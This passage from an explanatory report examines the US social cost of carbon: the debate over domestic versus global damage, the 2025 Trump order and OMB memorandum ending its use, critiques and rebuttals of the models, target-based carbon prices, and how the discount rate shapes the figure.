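- Larsen and colleagues (2023) looked at American tax incentives for three new technologies. They project that as the technologies get cheaper everywhere, other countries will eventually cut 2.4 to 2.9 tons for each ton cut in the United States.
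- Houser and colleagues (2023) compared what countries promised under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Depending on the period, the rest of the world pledged between 2.4 and 10.8 tons of cuts for each ton the United States pledged.

With the range from Houser and colleagues, the formula gives a one-ton cut a value to Americans of $54 to $189 using GIVE's estimate, or $126 to $437 using FrEDI's. These values are very generous because they credit the United States with every ton that other governments have pledged to cut, including tons they would have cut anyway. The high end of the range also applies only to the middle of the century, when the American share of emissions is smaller.

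Critics at the Cato Institute call the whole line of argument "wishful thinking". They write that the Paris pledges are not binding and that most countries are already missing them. They add that US agencies have long counted only the changes in behavior that current law or a binding agreement requires. An agency that credited its rule with cuts other governments might make would depart from that practice.

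The three studies measure how other countries respond to American policies and pledges, not whether they respond to the number in an American regulatory impact analysis. Canada and Israel did adapt the working group's global estimates, and in April 2023 Canada published interim values identical to EPA's new ones. Mexico announced in 2016 that it would align its approach with the American and Canadian ones, but the technical talks did not take place while Washington was using a domestic figure. These cases show that officials elsewhere pay attention to the American number, but not that they cut more emissions as a result.

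Reciprocity is still the best self-interested argument for going above the domestic figure. Even one ton cut abroad for each ton cut at home would double the value to Americans, so the argument does not require full cooperation. The economist Matthew Kotchen has calculated the carbon value each country would most like the whole world to adopt. For the United States, he puts it at nearly 75 percent of the global figure. Gayer and Viscusi themselves list reciprocity as a possible rationale for a global perspective. But the evidence does not support treating the full global figure as a measure of the American interest without saying how much foreign response that assumes.

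### Whether harm to foreigners counts in itself

Better data on trade or reciprocity would narrow the range for d and r, but would not settle whether an American agency should count the damage from a flood in Bangladesh that never affects an American. The two camps agree more than they seem to about what kind of question this is. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), which defends EPA's global figure, treats the choice as a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. Gayer and Viscusi likewise write that recent scholarship finds no answer in the principles of benefit-cost analysis, and they look instead to a society's ethical consensus as expressed in its laws. According to Resources for the Future, most economists appear to support the broader framing, but their expertise gives them no special authority on a question of this kind.

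The choice also has more than two options. If w is the weight given to a dollar of damage abroad, then

carbon value = damage at home + w × damage abroad

In GAO's figures for 2020, a ton of carbon dioxide does $7 of damage at home and $43 abroad. Giving the damage abroad a weight of zero produces the Trump administration's $7, a weight of one produces the working group's $50, and a weight of one half would produce about $29. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens, but owes something to the people its emissions harm elsewhere, has reason to choose a weight between zero and one, though no administration has done so.

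A weight of one also does not value lives equally, because it gives equal weight to each dollar people would pay, wherever they live. EPA scales the value of a death to local income, so the $10 million it assigns to an American death becomes about $1 million where incomes are a tenth as high.

Officials have mostly avoided defending the global figure on moral grounds. When OMB replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 in November 2023, it kept Americans as the usual focus. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the revision as retaining a global point of view in some cases. Nearly all of OMB's examples concerned American interests. An agency might count effects on foreigners because they stand in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure, because they bear on national security or diplomacy, or because counting them might induce other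 countries to act. The other ground was a legal obligation. President Trump ordered the 2003 version restored in January 2025.

Official defenders of the global figure justified it by American interests, so their case depends on disputed facts about spillovers and reciprocity. It would be much weaker if other countries turned out not to respond. A defense based on the harm to foreigners themselves would avoid that problem, but it would require an administration to tell voters that their money is partly for the benefit of people elsewhere. Reporting both the global and domestic figures, as proposed in a Cato Institute publication, would at least make that visible. An agency would still have to decide whether to issue a rule that cost $9 billion and brought gains of $31 billion to the world but perhaps only $4 billion to Americans.

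## The case for having no official dollar figure

In 2017 President Trump's officials replaced the working group's carbon value with a smaller one, and in 2025 they set out to stop using one at all. Some economists who want much stronger climate policy welcomed the 2025 change, because they too doubt that any model can produce a reliable dollar value. The administration treats the lack of a credible number as a reason to leave climate damage out of most decisions, whereas these economists want the government to choose an emissions target and look for the cheapest way to reach it.

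### The order and the memorandum

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing American Energy* (2025). In section 6, he charged that the social cost of carbon is politicized and has faulty logic, "a poor basis in empirical science" and no basis in legislation. He added that the calculation makes American industry uncompetitive, which shifts business to less efficient foreign energy producers and does more harm to the environment. This last objection concerns the effects of climate rules, not the value of each ton. An analyst can account for it by subtracting the extra foreign emissions from the tons a rule saves.

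The order gives no argument for its other charges, but two have some support in the record. Agencies adopted the figure under executive orders, and Congress never set one. The figure has also swung with the presidency, although Trump's own appointees made the first of those swings.

The order gave EPA 60 days to issue guidance and told it to consider eliminating the calculation from permitting and regulatory decisions. In March EPA announced that it was "revisiting" the figure. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the Biden administration had used the measurement to advance its climate agenda at major cost, but the announcement contained no new estimate or technical critique. OMB's regulatory office issued the guidance on May 5 after consulting EPA.

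Clark (2025) wrote that guidance, memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, as the office's acting head. An agency must first check whether its governing statute requires it to consider greenhouse gas emissions. If not, the agency should remove emissions from its rules and guidance as a factor in decisions. If so, it should do the least analysis that will satisfy the statute. An agency that counts tons of emissions because appeals courts expect it to should still not put a dollar value on them. Clark predicted that the occasions for a dollar valuation would be "few to none", and he kept the 2003 version of Circular A-4 as the guide for those.

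The memorandum is stricter than the order about global effects. President Trump had asked agencies that evaluated global effects to report them separately from domestic ones. Clark told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law required more.

His reason for not monetizing is that the uncertainties are "too great". He lists eight:

- whether, and how far, human emissions are changing the climate
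- how a changed climate affects the environment and the economy
- how climate and economy interact
- economic growth in every country
- world population
- new technology that might cut emissions or help people adapt
- the effect of emissions on regulated businesses in the United States
- the discount rate

Clark worries, with good reason, that officials will rely too much on "highly uncertain dollar figures" when they set them beside firmer costs. An agency might know the cost of a rule to within a third, while its estimate of the climate benefit could be off by a factor of ten. Once both are in dollars they look equally solid, but the total is only as reliable as the less certain one.

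Clark's list of eight uncertainties is weaker than the argument. If the first were in serious doubt, it would undermine any climate rule, with or without a dollar value. EPA's 2023 projections already assign probabilities to economic growth and population. Agencies also monetize compliance costs, even though new technology makes those uncertain too. Clark doesn't estimate how large any of the eight uncertainties is, so a reader cannot tell how much uncertainty would be acceptable.

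### Heritage's tests of the models

Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, did estimate the size of some of these uncertainties. Four days after the order, *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model* (Frei, Dayaratna and Gae 2025) reported results from rerunning one of EPA's models with different inputs. In May, *Social Cost of Carbon: DSCIM's Unreliable Foundations* (Gae and Dayaratna 2025) did the same for another EPA model. The table gives the average damage from a ton emitted in 2030, at EPA's 2 percent starting discount rate.

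| Assumption | GIVE | DSCIM |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's own inputs | $219 | $233 |
| Damage counted for about 150 years instead of nearly 300 | $127 | $81 |
| Climate sensitivity from Lewis (2022) | $195 | $97 |
| Climate sensitivity from Christy and McNider (2017) | $80 | $18 |

Both climate sensitivity studies estimate less warming than EPA does. With the lower of the two estimates, DSCIM gives a probability of about 39 percent that an extra ton does more good than harm, compared with about 15 percent with EPA's inputs. A higher discount rate also lowers the social cost. For a ton emitted in 2080, GIVE's average falls from $257 at the highest rate EPA used to $75 at a constant 7 percent.

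Heritage could not repeat the discounting test on DSCIM, because the model's damage function changes with the discount rate. Gae and Dayaratna asked EPA for the code to recalculate that function. EPA declined and referred them to the outside research group that had done the work on high-performance computers. The lack of access to the code is a fair complaint against an official figure, since the National Academies had asked for code that researchers could access.

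The tests show that the inputs matter a great deal, but not that every input is equally plausible. Cutting the horizon to 150 years, for instance, sets later damage to zero instead of forecasting it differently.

Frei and colleagues also accuse the Biden administration of picking assumptions to raise the figure, but one of their own results counts against this. When they used the older discounting method, a constant rate, and set it at 2 percent, the GIVE model's average for a ton emitted in 2020 was $697. EPA's newer method gave $190 with the same model, so an agency looking only for the largest number would have kept the older method.

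Another result supports Heritage's case more than its headline numbers do. In GIVE, the Lewis distribution lowers the average by only about a tenth, but it raises the standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs vary, from $155 to $4,782. A handful of extreme runs out of 10,000 must be keeping the average high. An official who saw only the $195 average would not know that it depended on so few runs.

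Still, every average in the table is above zero. Someone who accepts Heritage's preferred inputs has a case for a smaller figure, as the first Trump administration did. The case for having no figure needs the further argument that the number is so adjustable that officials will always change it to suit the rule they want. Heritage makes that argument and asks Congress to ban the figure by statute so that no later president can restore it by order. Lesser (2025), an energy economist, similarly says that the concept has some merit in theory but that its estimates often reflect the modelers' preferences and should not guide energy policy. The history of the US figure gives this view some support, but it equally supports the Academies' remedy, a fixed schedule of updates that outsiders can check, which no administration has yet tried.

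### The Energy Department's report and the economists' reply

On July 29, 2025, the Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. The review came too late to be a basis for the memorandum, but it makes the same case more fully. Its economics chapter, *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), compares the social cost of carbon with the inflation rate. Statisticians estimate inflation from market prices and understand the margin of error, but most climate damage has no market price. The five scientists therefore treat each carbon value as an "if-then" statement: if the assumptions hold, the damage is so many dollars. The dollar amount adds no evidence that the assumptions are true.

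This argument is logically correct, but it proves less than the group wants. Twelve economists, six of them at Harvard, replied in September in the Salata Institute's *Public Comment on the DOE* (2025). They wrote that "any estimate of any cost or benefit has assumptions" and that the useful question is how well evidence supports them. They say researchers have spent a decade replacing judgment with measurement. For example, estimates of the link between heat and deaths now come from historical records. They also say the evidence does not support the very low climate sensitivity in Dayaratna's earlier work.

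The Energy Department's group had claimed that EPA's 2023 increase came from new assumptions, not from new data or better methods. Prest (2025) tested this claim in *Comments on Chapter 11*. The group's main example of a bad assumption was EPA's estimate of farm losses. Removing farm losses altogether lowers EPA's value for a 2030 ton from $230 to $194. Prest then removed farm losses from the Resources for the Future model, restored the old constant 3 percent discount rate, and got $84 for a 2020 ton, well above the working group's $51. Newer projections, climate modeling and damage studies must account for the difference. Prest is one of the twelve economists, and he, Frances Moore and James Stock worked on research that EPA used, so they are partly defending their own work. But anyone can redo the subtraction for farm losses from EPA's published table.

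The economists also dispute that uncertainty justifies inaction. They cite the economist William Brainard's 1967 result that, under ordinary conditions, a policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works should do somewhat less of it but not stop altogether. They add that uncertainty becomes a reason to do more when losses could be extreme.

The Energy Department's group did not keep to its own position. At the end of the chapter, it argues that many climate regulations, such as electric vehicle mandates, cost more per ton than any mainstream estimate of the social cost of carbon, and that this alone shows they fail a cost-benefit test. Estimates good enough to reject a rule are also good enough to support one. As the economists point out, the test also leaves out other benefits a rule may have, such as cleaner air.

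Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported that in January 2026 federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law on outside advisory committees when it set up the group. The court was satisfied that the government had since repaired the harm by disclosing records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The ruling is about procedure and doesn't bear on whether the group was right about assumptions.

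### Critics who want stronger climate policy

The best-known attack on the models came twelve years before the memorandum, from Robert Pindyck of MIT, an economist who takes climate risk very seriously and whose survey of experts EPA cites. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Analysts have no agreed basis for choosing inputs such as the discount rate, yet these inputs drive the results. He wrote that the damage functions had no foundation in theory or evidence, and that analysts could learn nothing from the models about a climate catastrophe, which he considers the most important part of the problem. He attributed much of the disagreement between William Nordhaus, who favored modest early emissions cuts, and Nicholas Stern, who favored deep ones, to the inputs each had chosen.

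Opponents of climate rules like to quote Pindyck. The Institute for Energy Research reprints his remark that "reasonable" is "very much in the eye of the modeler". But he does not object to having a number. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), he responds to the argument that policy analysis needs some kind of model. He writes, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpts, that "a simpler and more transparent approach" would be better. His survey was one such approach. His complaint about discounting still applies in full, but his complaint about damage functions is weaker now because DSCIM and GIVE draw on measurements that the models of 2013 mostly lacked.

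Noah Kaufman, a Columbia University economist who worked on valuing emission cuts for the Biden administration, goes further than Pindyck. After Trump ended the use of the figure, Kaufman wrote in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that the president "may have the better argument" on this narrow question.

Biden's officials had defended their estimates as a safe minimum because they counted only part of the damage. Kaufman answers that this holds only if the counted part is reliable, and he thinks it isn't. The models extrapolate from how people responded to temperature in the past, over centuries in which technology, wealth and habits will change. Economists have distrusted this kind of extrapolation since the 1970s, when Robert Lucas argued that people behave differently once their circumstances change. If people adapt better than they did in the past,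 the estimate of the counted damage is too high. Leaving out the other damage makes the total too low, and nobody can say which error is larger.

Kaufman also objects that the method gives little weight to the losses of the poor, because it adds up what each person would pay to avoid harm and the poor can pay little. Kaufman's other objection is that the method relies on interest rates in financial markets, which were never meant to determine what one generation owes another.

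His separate political argument is that the figure is "a fragile foundation for policy", because a politician or judge can justify nearly any decision by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. He also thinks falsely precise claims damage trust in the climate science behind them. These objections don't amount to support for the administration's rollback. "Unquantifiable does not mean small," he writes. Governments work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without pricing a nuclear war, and people buy life insurance without knowing exactly what their death would cost their families.

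The insurance example poses a bigger problem for his argument than he admits. A buyer who can't estimate the loss still has to choose how much coverage to buy. Likewise, a regulator has to decide whether to require emissions cuts that cost $50 a ton or $500 a ton, and believing that the damage is large isn't enough to make that choice.

### A price worked out from a target

Kaufman proposes using an emissions target for that. The government first decides how much to cut and by when. Analysts then find the cheapest set of measures that meets the target. The target-consistent price is the cost per ton of the most expensive measure in that set. Suppose a country must cut 100 million tons a year, and the cheapest measures that achieve this range from $5 to $120 a ton. The price is $120. A department should go ahead with a new project that cuts emissions at $90 a ton, but should look for cheaper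 cuts if the project costs $200 a ton.

The method avoids the damage function and the argument about whose damage to count. It still needs forecasts of growth and technology, but for decades instead of centuries. Unlike a damage estimate, the price can fall when solar panels get cheaper, even if scientists have learned that warming is more dangerous than they thought.

Kaufman (2026) explains in *What economists just don't get about climate change* why he wants analysts to start from a long-run goal. About two thirds of the fall in carbon emissions from American power plants between 2005 and 2019 came from replacing coal with gas. A gas plant emits roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about one ton, so the switch was a cheap way to cut the next ton. But the switch can be made only once, and the gas plants still emit carbon dioxide. A country aiming for net-zero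 emissions may do better to pay early for more expensive technologies that can get it there.

Britain switched in 2009. One reason its officials gave was "the considerable uncertainty that exists surrounding estimates of the SCC", as quoted by the Center on Global Energy Policy. The other was the Climate Change Act of 2008, which had made emission targets legally binding.

Britain's central value for a ton emitted in 2030 was £70 when the government adopted the method. In 2021 the government raised it to £280, after Parliament had tightened the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. Allowing for inflation, the value roughly tripled, nearly matching EPA's increase from $51 to $190. The official range is also wide, at 50 percent either side of the central value. In France, a commission under the economist Alain Quinet recommended a 2030 value of €100 in 2008 and €250 in 2019, by which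 time the country had changed its target from a fourfold cut in emissions to carbon neutrality.

A target-consistent price is therefore not inherently steadier than a damage estimate, but the cause of each large change is visible. In Britain the value rose because elected politicians had chosen a stricter goal, so voters who disliked the new number knew which decision to blame.

A price derived from an emissions target cannot, however, show that the target is worth its cost. Whoever sets the target has already made a rough judgment about damage, and the price only reflects that judgment. Someone who thinks net zero by 2050 is a mistake has no reason to accept the price that follows from it.

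In 2022, Stern and his co-authors proposed that the US government also adopt a target-based value. Kaufman is sympathetic but concedes that the United States has no law like Britain's and may not get one soon. A target set by the president would have given little protection in 2025, because the order that disbanded the working group also revoked Executive Order 14057, in which President Biden had stated the goal of net-zero emissions across the economy by 2050. A carbon price derived from that goal would have lost its basis on the same day as the $190 figure.

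### Whether leaving a harm out treats it as zero

Defenders of an official figure often say that an agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculation values that damage at zero. Whether that is true depends on what the agency leaves out. For example, a rule might cost $300 million, bring $100 million in benefits from cleaner air, and prevent ten million tons of emissions in 2030.

An agency that declines to monetize can still report the ten million tons. The official who decides then knows how much the tons would have to be worth:

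break-even value = (cost − other benefits) ÷ tons cut

If a rule has a net cost of $200 million before counting its effect on emissions, and it cuts emissions by ten million tons, it breaks even when avoiding a ton is worth $20. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when an agency can't put a dollar value on an important effect. If the agency says only that emissions will fall, without estimating by how much, nobody can work out the $20. If it doesn't consider emissions at all, its analysis shows a net loss of $200 million, the same result as if emissions did no harm.

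Kaufman's argument supports only the first of these omissions, but the memorandum also requires the other two wherever a statute allows. Clark's case about uncertain dollar figures can't justify those two, because engineers can usually estimate tons of emissions about as well as they estimate compliance costs. To justify ignoring emissions altogether, the administration relies on the separate claim that agencies should weigh only what Congress told them to weigh. That claim doesn't depend on how uncertain the social cost of carbon is.

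Even the mildest omission causes problems in practice. A summary table with $100 million of benefits and $300 million of costs shows a net loss, and a hurried reader may miss the paragraph about tons. President Clinton's order on regulation, which is still the basis for these analyses, requires agencies to recognize that some benefits are hard to quantify but does not specify how much weight to give them, so officials must decide. If costs and benefits settle the matter, deciding whether to approve the rule in the example means judging whether a ton is worth at least $20. Without a common figure, agencies can make this judgment differently, as they did before 2009.

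The break-even value at least shows when the dispute over the models matters. A rule that breaks even at $20 a ton would pass on seven of the eight averages in Heritage's tests and fail only on the lowest, $18. A rule that breaks even at $150 would pass on three and fail on five, so the agency would have to choose among the assumptions.

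## How much of the swing comes from the discount rate

Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 2.3, and raising it from 3 to 7 percent divides it by roughly seven. But the choice of whose damage to count explains more of the increase from EPA's $7 under the first Trump administration to $190 under President Biden than the discount rate does. The rate is the largest cause only when the comparison includes the $1 figure, which EPA calculated at 7 percent.

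### How discounting shrinks distant damage

Analysts convert future damage to its value today with one formula:

present value = damage / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the damage occurs. At a 2 percent rate, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is valued at about $138 today, because 1.02 to the 100th power is about 7.24, and $1,000 divided by 7.24 is about $138. If $138 were invested today at 2 percent above inflation, it would grow to about $1,000 by the time the damage occurred.

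| Discount rate | $1,000 in 30 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $552 | $138 | $19 |
| 2.5% | $477 | $85 | $7.20 |
| 3% | $412 | $52 | $2.70 |
| 5% | $231 | $7.60 | $0.06 |
| 7% | $131 | $1.15 | Under one cent |

For a rule whose benefits all arrive within ten years, using a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 3 percent raises their present value by at most about a tenth. It raises the present value of benefits 100 years away by a factor of 2.7, and of benefits 200 years away by a factor of seven. A ton of carbon dioxide does damage throughout this period, so the carbon value is much more sensitive to the rate than the value of, say, a workplace safety rule.

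### Where 3, 7 and 2 percent came from

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 includes both the 3 and 7 percent rates. The 3 percent rate is meant to show how people trade spending now against spending later. OMB based it on the after-inflation return on ten-year Treasury securities between 1973 and 2002. The 7 percent rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, OMB adopted that rate in 1992, when it lowered its recommended rate from 10 percent.

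The argument for 7 percent is about opportunity cost. A company that spends money complying with a rule can't invest that money, and if the investment would have earned 7 percent, a rule that returns 3 percent leaves later generations poorer. This worry is reasonable for rules that displace investment, but EPA points out that the climate models express damage as lost consumption, so the consumption rate fits. *Circular A-4* (2025), an overview of the new guidance, explains that in 2023 OMB replaced the 7 percent rate with a method called the shadow price of capital. If a dollar of lost investment would have supported $1.20 of consumption, the analyst enters the cost as $1.20 and then discounts everything at the consumption rate. This adjusts the costs that displace investment without reducing the value of distant benefits.

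The 2003 circular also recommended considering rates below 3 percent for rules with important effects on later generations. So when President Trump told agencies in 2017 to follow it, they could still use a lower rate as well as a higher one. EPA used 3 and 7 percent for its main estimates.

For its 2023 estimates, EPA repeated OMB's bond calculation with newer data. The average real return on ten-year Treasuries was between 1.55 and 1.98 percent from 1991 to 2020, depending on the estimate of investors' expected inflation, and between 2.12 and 2.80 percent from 1973 to 2020. EPA chose starting rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent, with 2 percent as the central rate.

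OMB reached 2 percent by a slightly different route in its revision of Circular A-4 that November. OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023) averaged bond returns from 1993 to 2022, which gave 1.7 percent, the rate in the April draft. It then added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that OMB decided after public comment that this measure better reflects how shoppers substitute one product for another when prices change. The extra 0.3 points lower the present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years from $185 to $138.

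Some of OMB's peer reviewers questioned the precision of the 1.7 percent discount rate. In a review posted by the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, Kip Viscusi, who had co-written the defense of a domestic figure, called 1.7 percent "more fine tuning than is warranted" and suggested 2 percent. He also warned that courts would want a strong economic justification for whichever rate OMB chose. Joseph Aldy found a lower rate reasonable but disliked having only one, according to the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis's *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (2024). Cary Coglianese wrote that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision".

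### The short life of the 2023 circular

The revised circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on January 31, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). Section 6(b) told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one of September 17, 2003 (Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, which it lists under February 12. Cordes (2026), another of the peer reviewers, dates the rescission to January, the month of the order.

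The 2023 version of A-94, a companion circular on federal spending programs, lasted a little longer. On April 8, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) replaced it with the 1992 version.

President Trump's stated reason for the order was the general burden of regulation, and the order contains no argument about interest rates. It restored 3 and 7 percent as the standard discount rates. The White House regulatory office (OIRA) also uses 7 percent to keep its running total of regulatory costs under the order. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 counts as $187 million in 2024 terms.

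### What higher bond yields do to the case for 2 percent

EPA chose its discount rates after a long decline in interest rates, but bond yields have risen since 2022. If bond yields of 3 percent justified a 3 percent discount rate in the past, a large enough rise in yields would justify that rate again.

The rise would have to be very large, because EPA's central rate of 2 percent was already well above yields at their lowest. Ten-year Treasuries returned an average of only 0.2 percent after inflation from 2011 to 2020, but EPA used an average that went back to 1991. Yields could therefore rise a long way from their lows and still only reach EPA's rate.

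The government's own forecasts suggest that they have roughly caught up. OMB publishes a yearly forecast of Treasury rates after inflation, for use in decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building.

| Forecast for | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 1.6% | 2.0% |

OMB made the 2004 forecast, based on the 2005 budget, in the months after it issued the original Circular A-4, and the forecast fits a 3 percent rate well. The OMB (2025) forecast came out in the last days of the Biden administration, and the latest, from OMB (2026), uses the economic assumptions in President Trump's own budget. OMB says these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a market price. Still, the Trump administration, which restored the 3 percent rate, expects the government to borrow at about 2 percent.

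Long averages also move slowly. The update that the revoked circular scheduled for 2026 would have replaced the three oldest years in its 30-year window with three new ones. Even if bonds had paid two percentage points more in the new years than in the old ones, the average would have risen by only 0.2 points.

The case for 3 percent is stronger if the drop in interest rates after 1990 was long but temporary. EPA cites estimates by Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch of the level around which interest rates now fluctuate. Their three statistical models give 1.3, 1.9 and 2.4 percent with data from 1968 on, and 1.5 to 3 percent with data going back to 1798. On these estimates, higher yields weaken the case for EPA's lowest rate, 1.5 percent, more than the case for 2 percent, and 3 percent is at the top of the range from the longer data. *Comments for the Record*, from the center-right policy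 institute American Action Forum, accepted OMB's method as a defensible update of an old calculation but raised concerns about the low rate it produced.

### Growth and the Ramsey formula

EPA's 2 percent is a starting rate. After that, the rate in each simulated future follows the Ramsey formula, ρ + (η × g), where ρ is pure time preference, η is aversion to inequality, and g is growth in consumption per person.

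If growth is 2 percent a year, EPA's central values of 0.2 percent for ρ and 1.24 for η give a discount rate of 0.2 + (1.24 × 2), or about 2.7 percent. After 35 years people consume twice as much as today, so an extra dollar is worth only 42 percent as much to them. Pure time preference reduces that value by a further 7 percent. Damage of $1,000 in that year therefore counts for about $395 now, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the expectation that its victims will be richer than we are, rather than from their being born later.

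Most of the discount rate comes from consumption growth, so the rate falls sharply if growth is low. The projections EPA used have consumption growing slowly over the very long run. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, the study behind one of EPA's damage estimates, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) report median growth of 0.88 percent a year between 2020 and 2300. At that growth rate, EPA's central values give a discount rate of about 1.3 percent.

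### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant harm

Nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower discount rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 today at 1 percent and $7.60 at 5 percent. The correct estimate is the average of these two values, $189, which is what a single rate of about 1.7 percent would give. Averaging the rates instead gives 3 percent, which values the damage at only $52. For damage in 200 years, the equivalent single rate falls to about 1.35 percent, because by then the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average.

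The argument depends on rates staying high or low for long periods. If they varied independently from year to year, the highs and lows would mostly cancel out within each possible future. OMB modeled this persistence for its 2023 circular by simulating 100,000 interest rate paths, with a slowly drifting trend and shorter cycles around it. The resulting discount rate starts at 2 percent, begins to fall in 2080 and reaches 1.1 percent in 2164. Using this schedule instead of a constant 2 percent raises the present value of $1,000 of damage in 150 years from $51 to about $79.

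The link between growth and damage can also work in the opposite direction. A richer world has more to lose in dollars and will pay more to avoid harm, so the largest dollar damage often occurs in futures with fast growth. The Ramsey formula discounts those futures more heavily than a constant rate does. EPA warns that ignoring the link can make the social cost of carbon too high. This probably explains much of the gap between EPA's $190 and the $697 that Heritage's analysts got from the GIVE model at a constant 2 percent rate.

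### The 2022 breakdown and the 2017 change

Rennert and colleagues started from the 2016 version of DICE, which gave $44 a ton. New projections, a new climate model and Ramsey discounting that starts at 3 percent raised the estimate to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the starting discount rate from 3 to 2 percent raised it to $185. By their count, this last step accounts for 74 percent of the total increase.

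That percentage depends on the order of the steps. The rate change came last, so it multiplied a number that the other changes had already enlarged. If it had come first and had the same proportional effect, it would have raised DICE's $44 to about $102 and accounted for only about 40 percent of the total increase. The table below uses ratios, which avoid most of this problem, to compare the 2022 steps with EPA's 2017 change, as GAO reported it.

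| Change | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: global to domestic damage, at 3% | $50 | $7 | Divided by about 7 |
| 2017: rate raised from 3% to 7% | $7 | $1 | Divided by roughly 7 |
| 2022: new projections, climate model and form of discounting | $44 | $59 | Multiplied by 1.3 |
| 2022: new damage functions | $59 | $80 | Multiplied by 1.4 |
| 2022: starting rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $80 | $185 | Multiplied by 2.3 |

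GAO's values are in 2018 dollars, and those of Rennert and colleagues are in 2020 dollars. Because of rounding, the true factor in the second row could be from about 4 to 15.

New York State's rerun of the old models at 2 percent supports the last row, since it raised the official figure by a factor of 2.4. The 27-fold gap between the $7 and the $190 is then the product of about 7 from counting global damage, about 2.4 from the lower rate, and about 1.6 from everything else EPA changed. If we start from the $1 figure instead, the rate contributes a factor of about 17 (7 × 2.4), and counting global damage still contributes about 7.

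The 1.6 understates how much the science changed, because newer damage studies raised the figure while lower projected emissions and the Ramsey formula probably held it down. But it still means that most of the swing comes from two choices, whose losses to count and how to discount them.

### Whether to read the rate from markets or choose it on ethical grounds

EPA mainly takes the descriptive approach, which infers the discount rate from what people do with their money. Suppose a rule costs $200 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years. If safe investments pay 2 percent, the government could invest $138 instead, compensate the victims in full, and have $62 left over. On this view, using a discount rate below the market rate means paying more than necessary to protect future people.

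The weak point is that nobody sets up the fund. EPA acknowledges this but adds that each generation leaves the next one knowledge, roads and other capital. It is also unclear which market's rate to use. Climate damage lasts for centuries, and no safe asset has a maturity that long. The nearest evidence comes from very long housing contracts in Britain and Singapore, where buyers discount claims 100 years away at 2.6 percent. The researchers treat this rate as an upper limit because housing is riskier than government debt. But many people borrow on credit cards or from payday lenders at far higher rates. Glenn Blomquist, another of OMB's reviewers, cited work that puts the rate for society as a whole well above 2 or 3 percent once it includes such borrowers.

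The prescriptive approach starts from a judgment about how much later generations should count. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give their well-being less weight merely because they live later. Bond yields can't settle this question, because people who aren't yet born can't buy bonds, and yields mostly reflect how much today's savers value their own old age. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most climate rules, also treats the social discount rate as a normative choice in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*.

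Starting from ethics does not guarantee a low rate, however. If pure time preference is zero, as Ramsey wanted, and growth is 2 percent, then an η of 1 gives a discount rate of 2 percent, and $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts for $138. Someone who cares more about inequality might also set pure time preference to zero but set η at 2. The rate is then 4 percent and the same damage counts for $20, about a seventh as much, because its victims are expected to be much richer than the people paying to prevent it.

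Evidence can settle much of the dispute. It can show what bonds have returned, how long interest rates stay high or low, and whether the cost of a rule comes out of investment or consumption. It can also improve growth forecasts, though not by much for the year 2200. On present evidence, a discount rate of 7 percent is hard to defend for damage that the models already express as lost consumption.

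Data can't determine whether the preferences of today's savers should bind people who had no part in them, or how much a dollar matters to someone richer. Analysts chose EPA's values for ρ and η to make the formula reproduce bond market data, so the 0.2 percent doesn't measure what anyone thinks future people deserve. Three surveys asked experts which rate was appropriate, and each found a median of 2 percent, but the answers mix knowledge of markets with moral opinion. Starting rates between 1.5 and 3 percent all have serious defenders, and over that range the average estimate in the model used by Rennert and colleagues falls from $308 a ton to $80.

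## How the figures treat catastrophe and missing damage

Discounting applies only to damage that a model has counted. EPA's $190 a ton is based mainly on deaths from heat and cold, crops, energy use, lost working time and rising seas. It leaves out most damage from storms, floods and wildfires, and most of the abrupt changes that people mean by "climate catastrophe". Research since 2024 has produced values from about $150 to more than $1,200 a ton. The widest gap depends on which past temperature swings researchers use to estimate the effects of lasting warming.

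### What a damage function can say about a much hotter world

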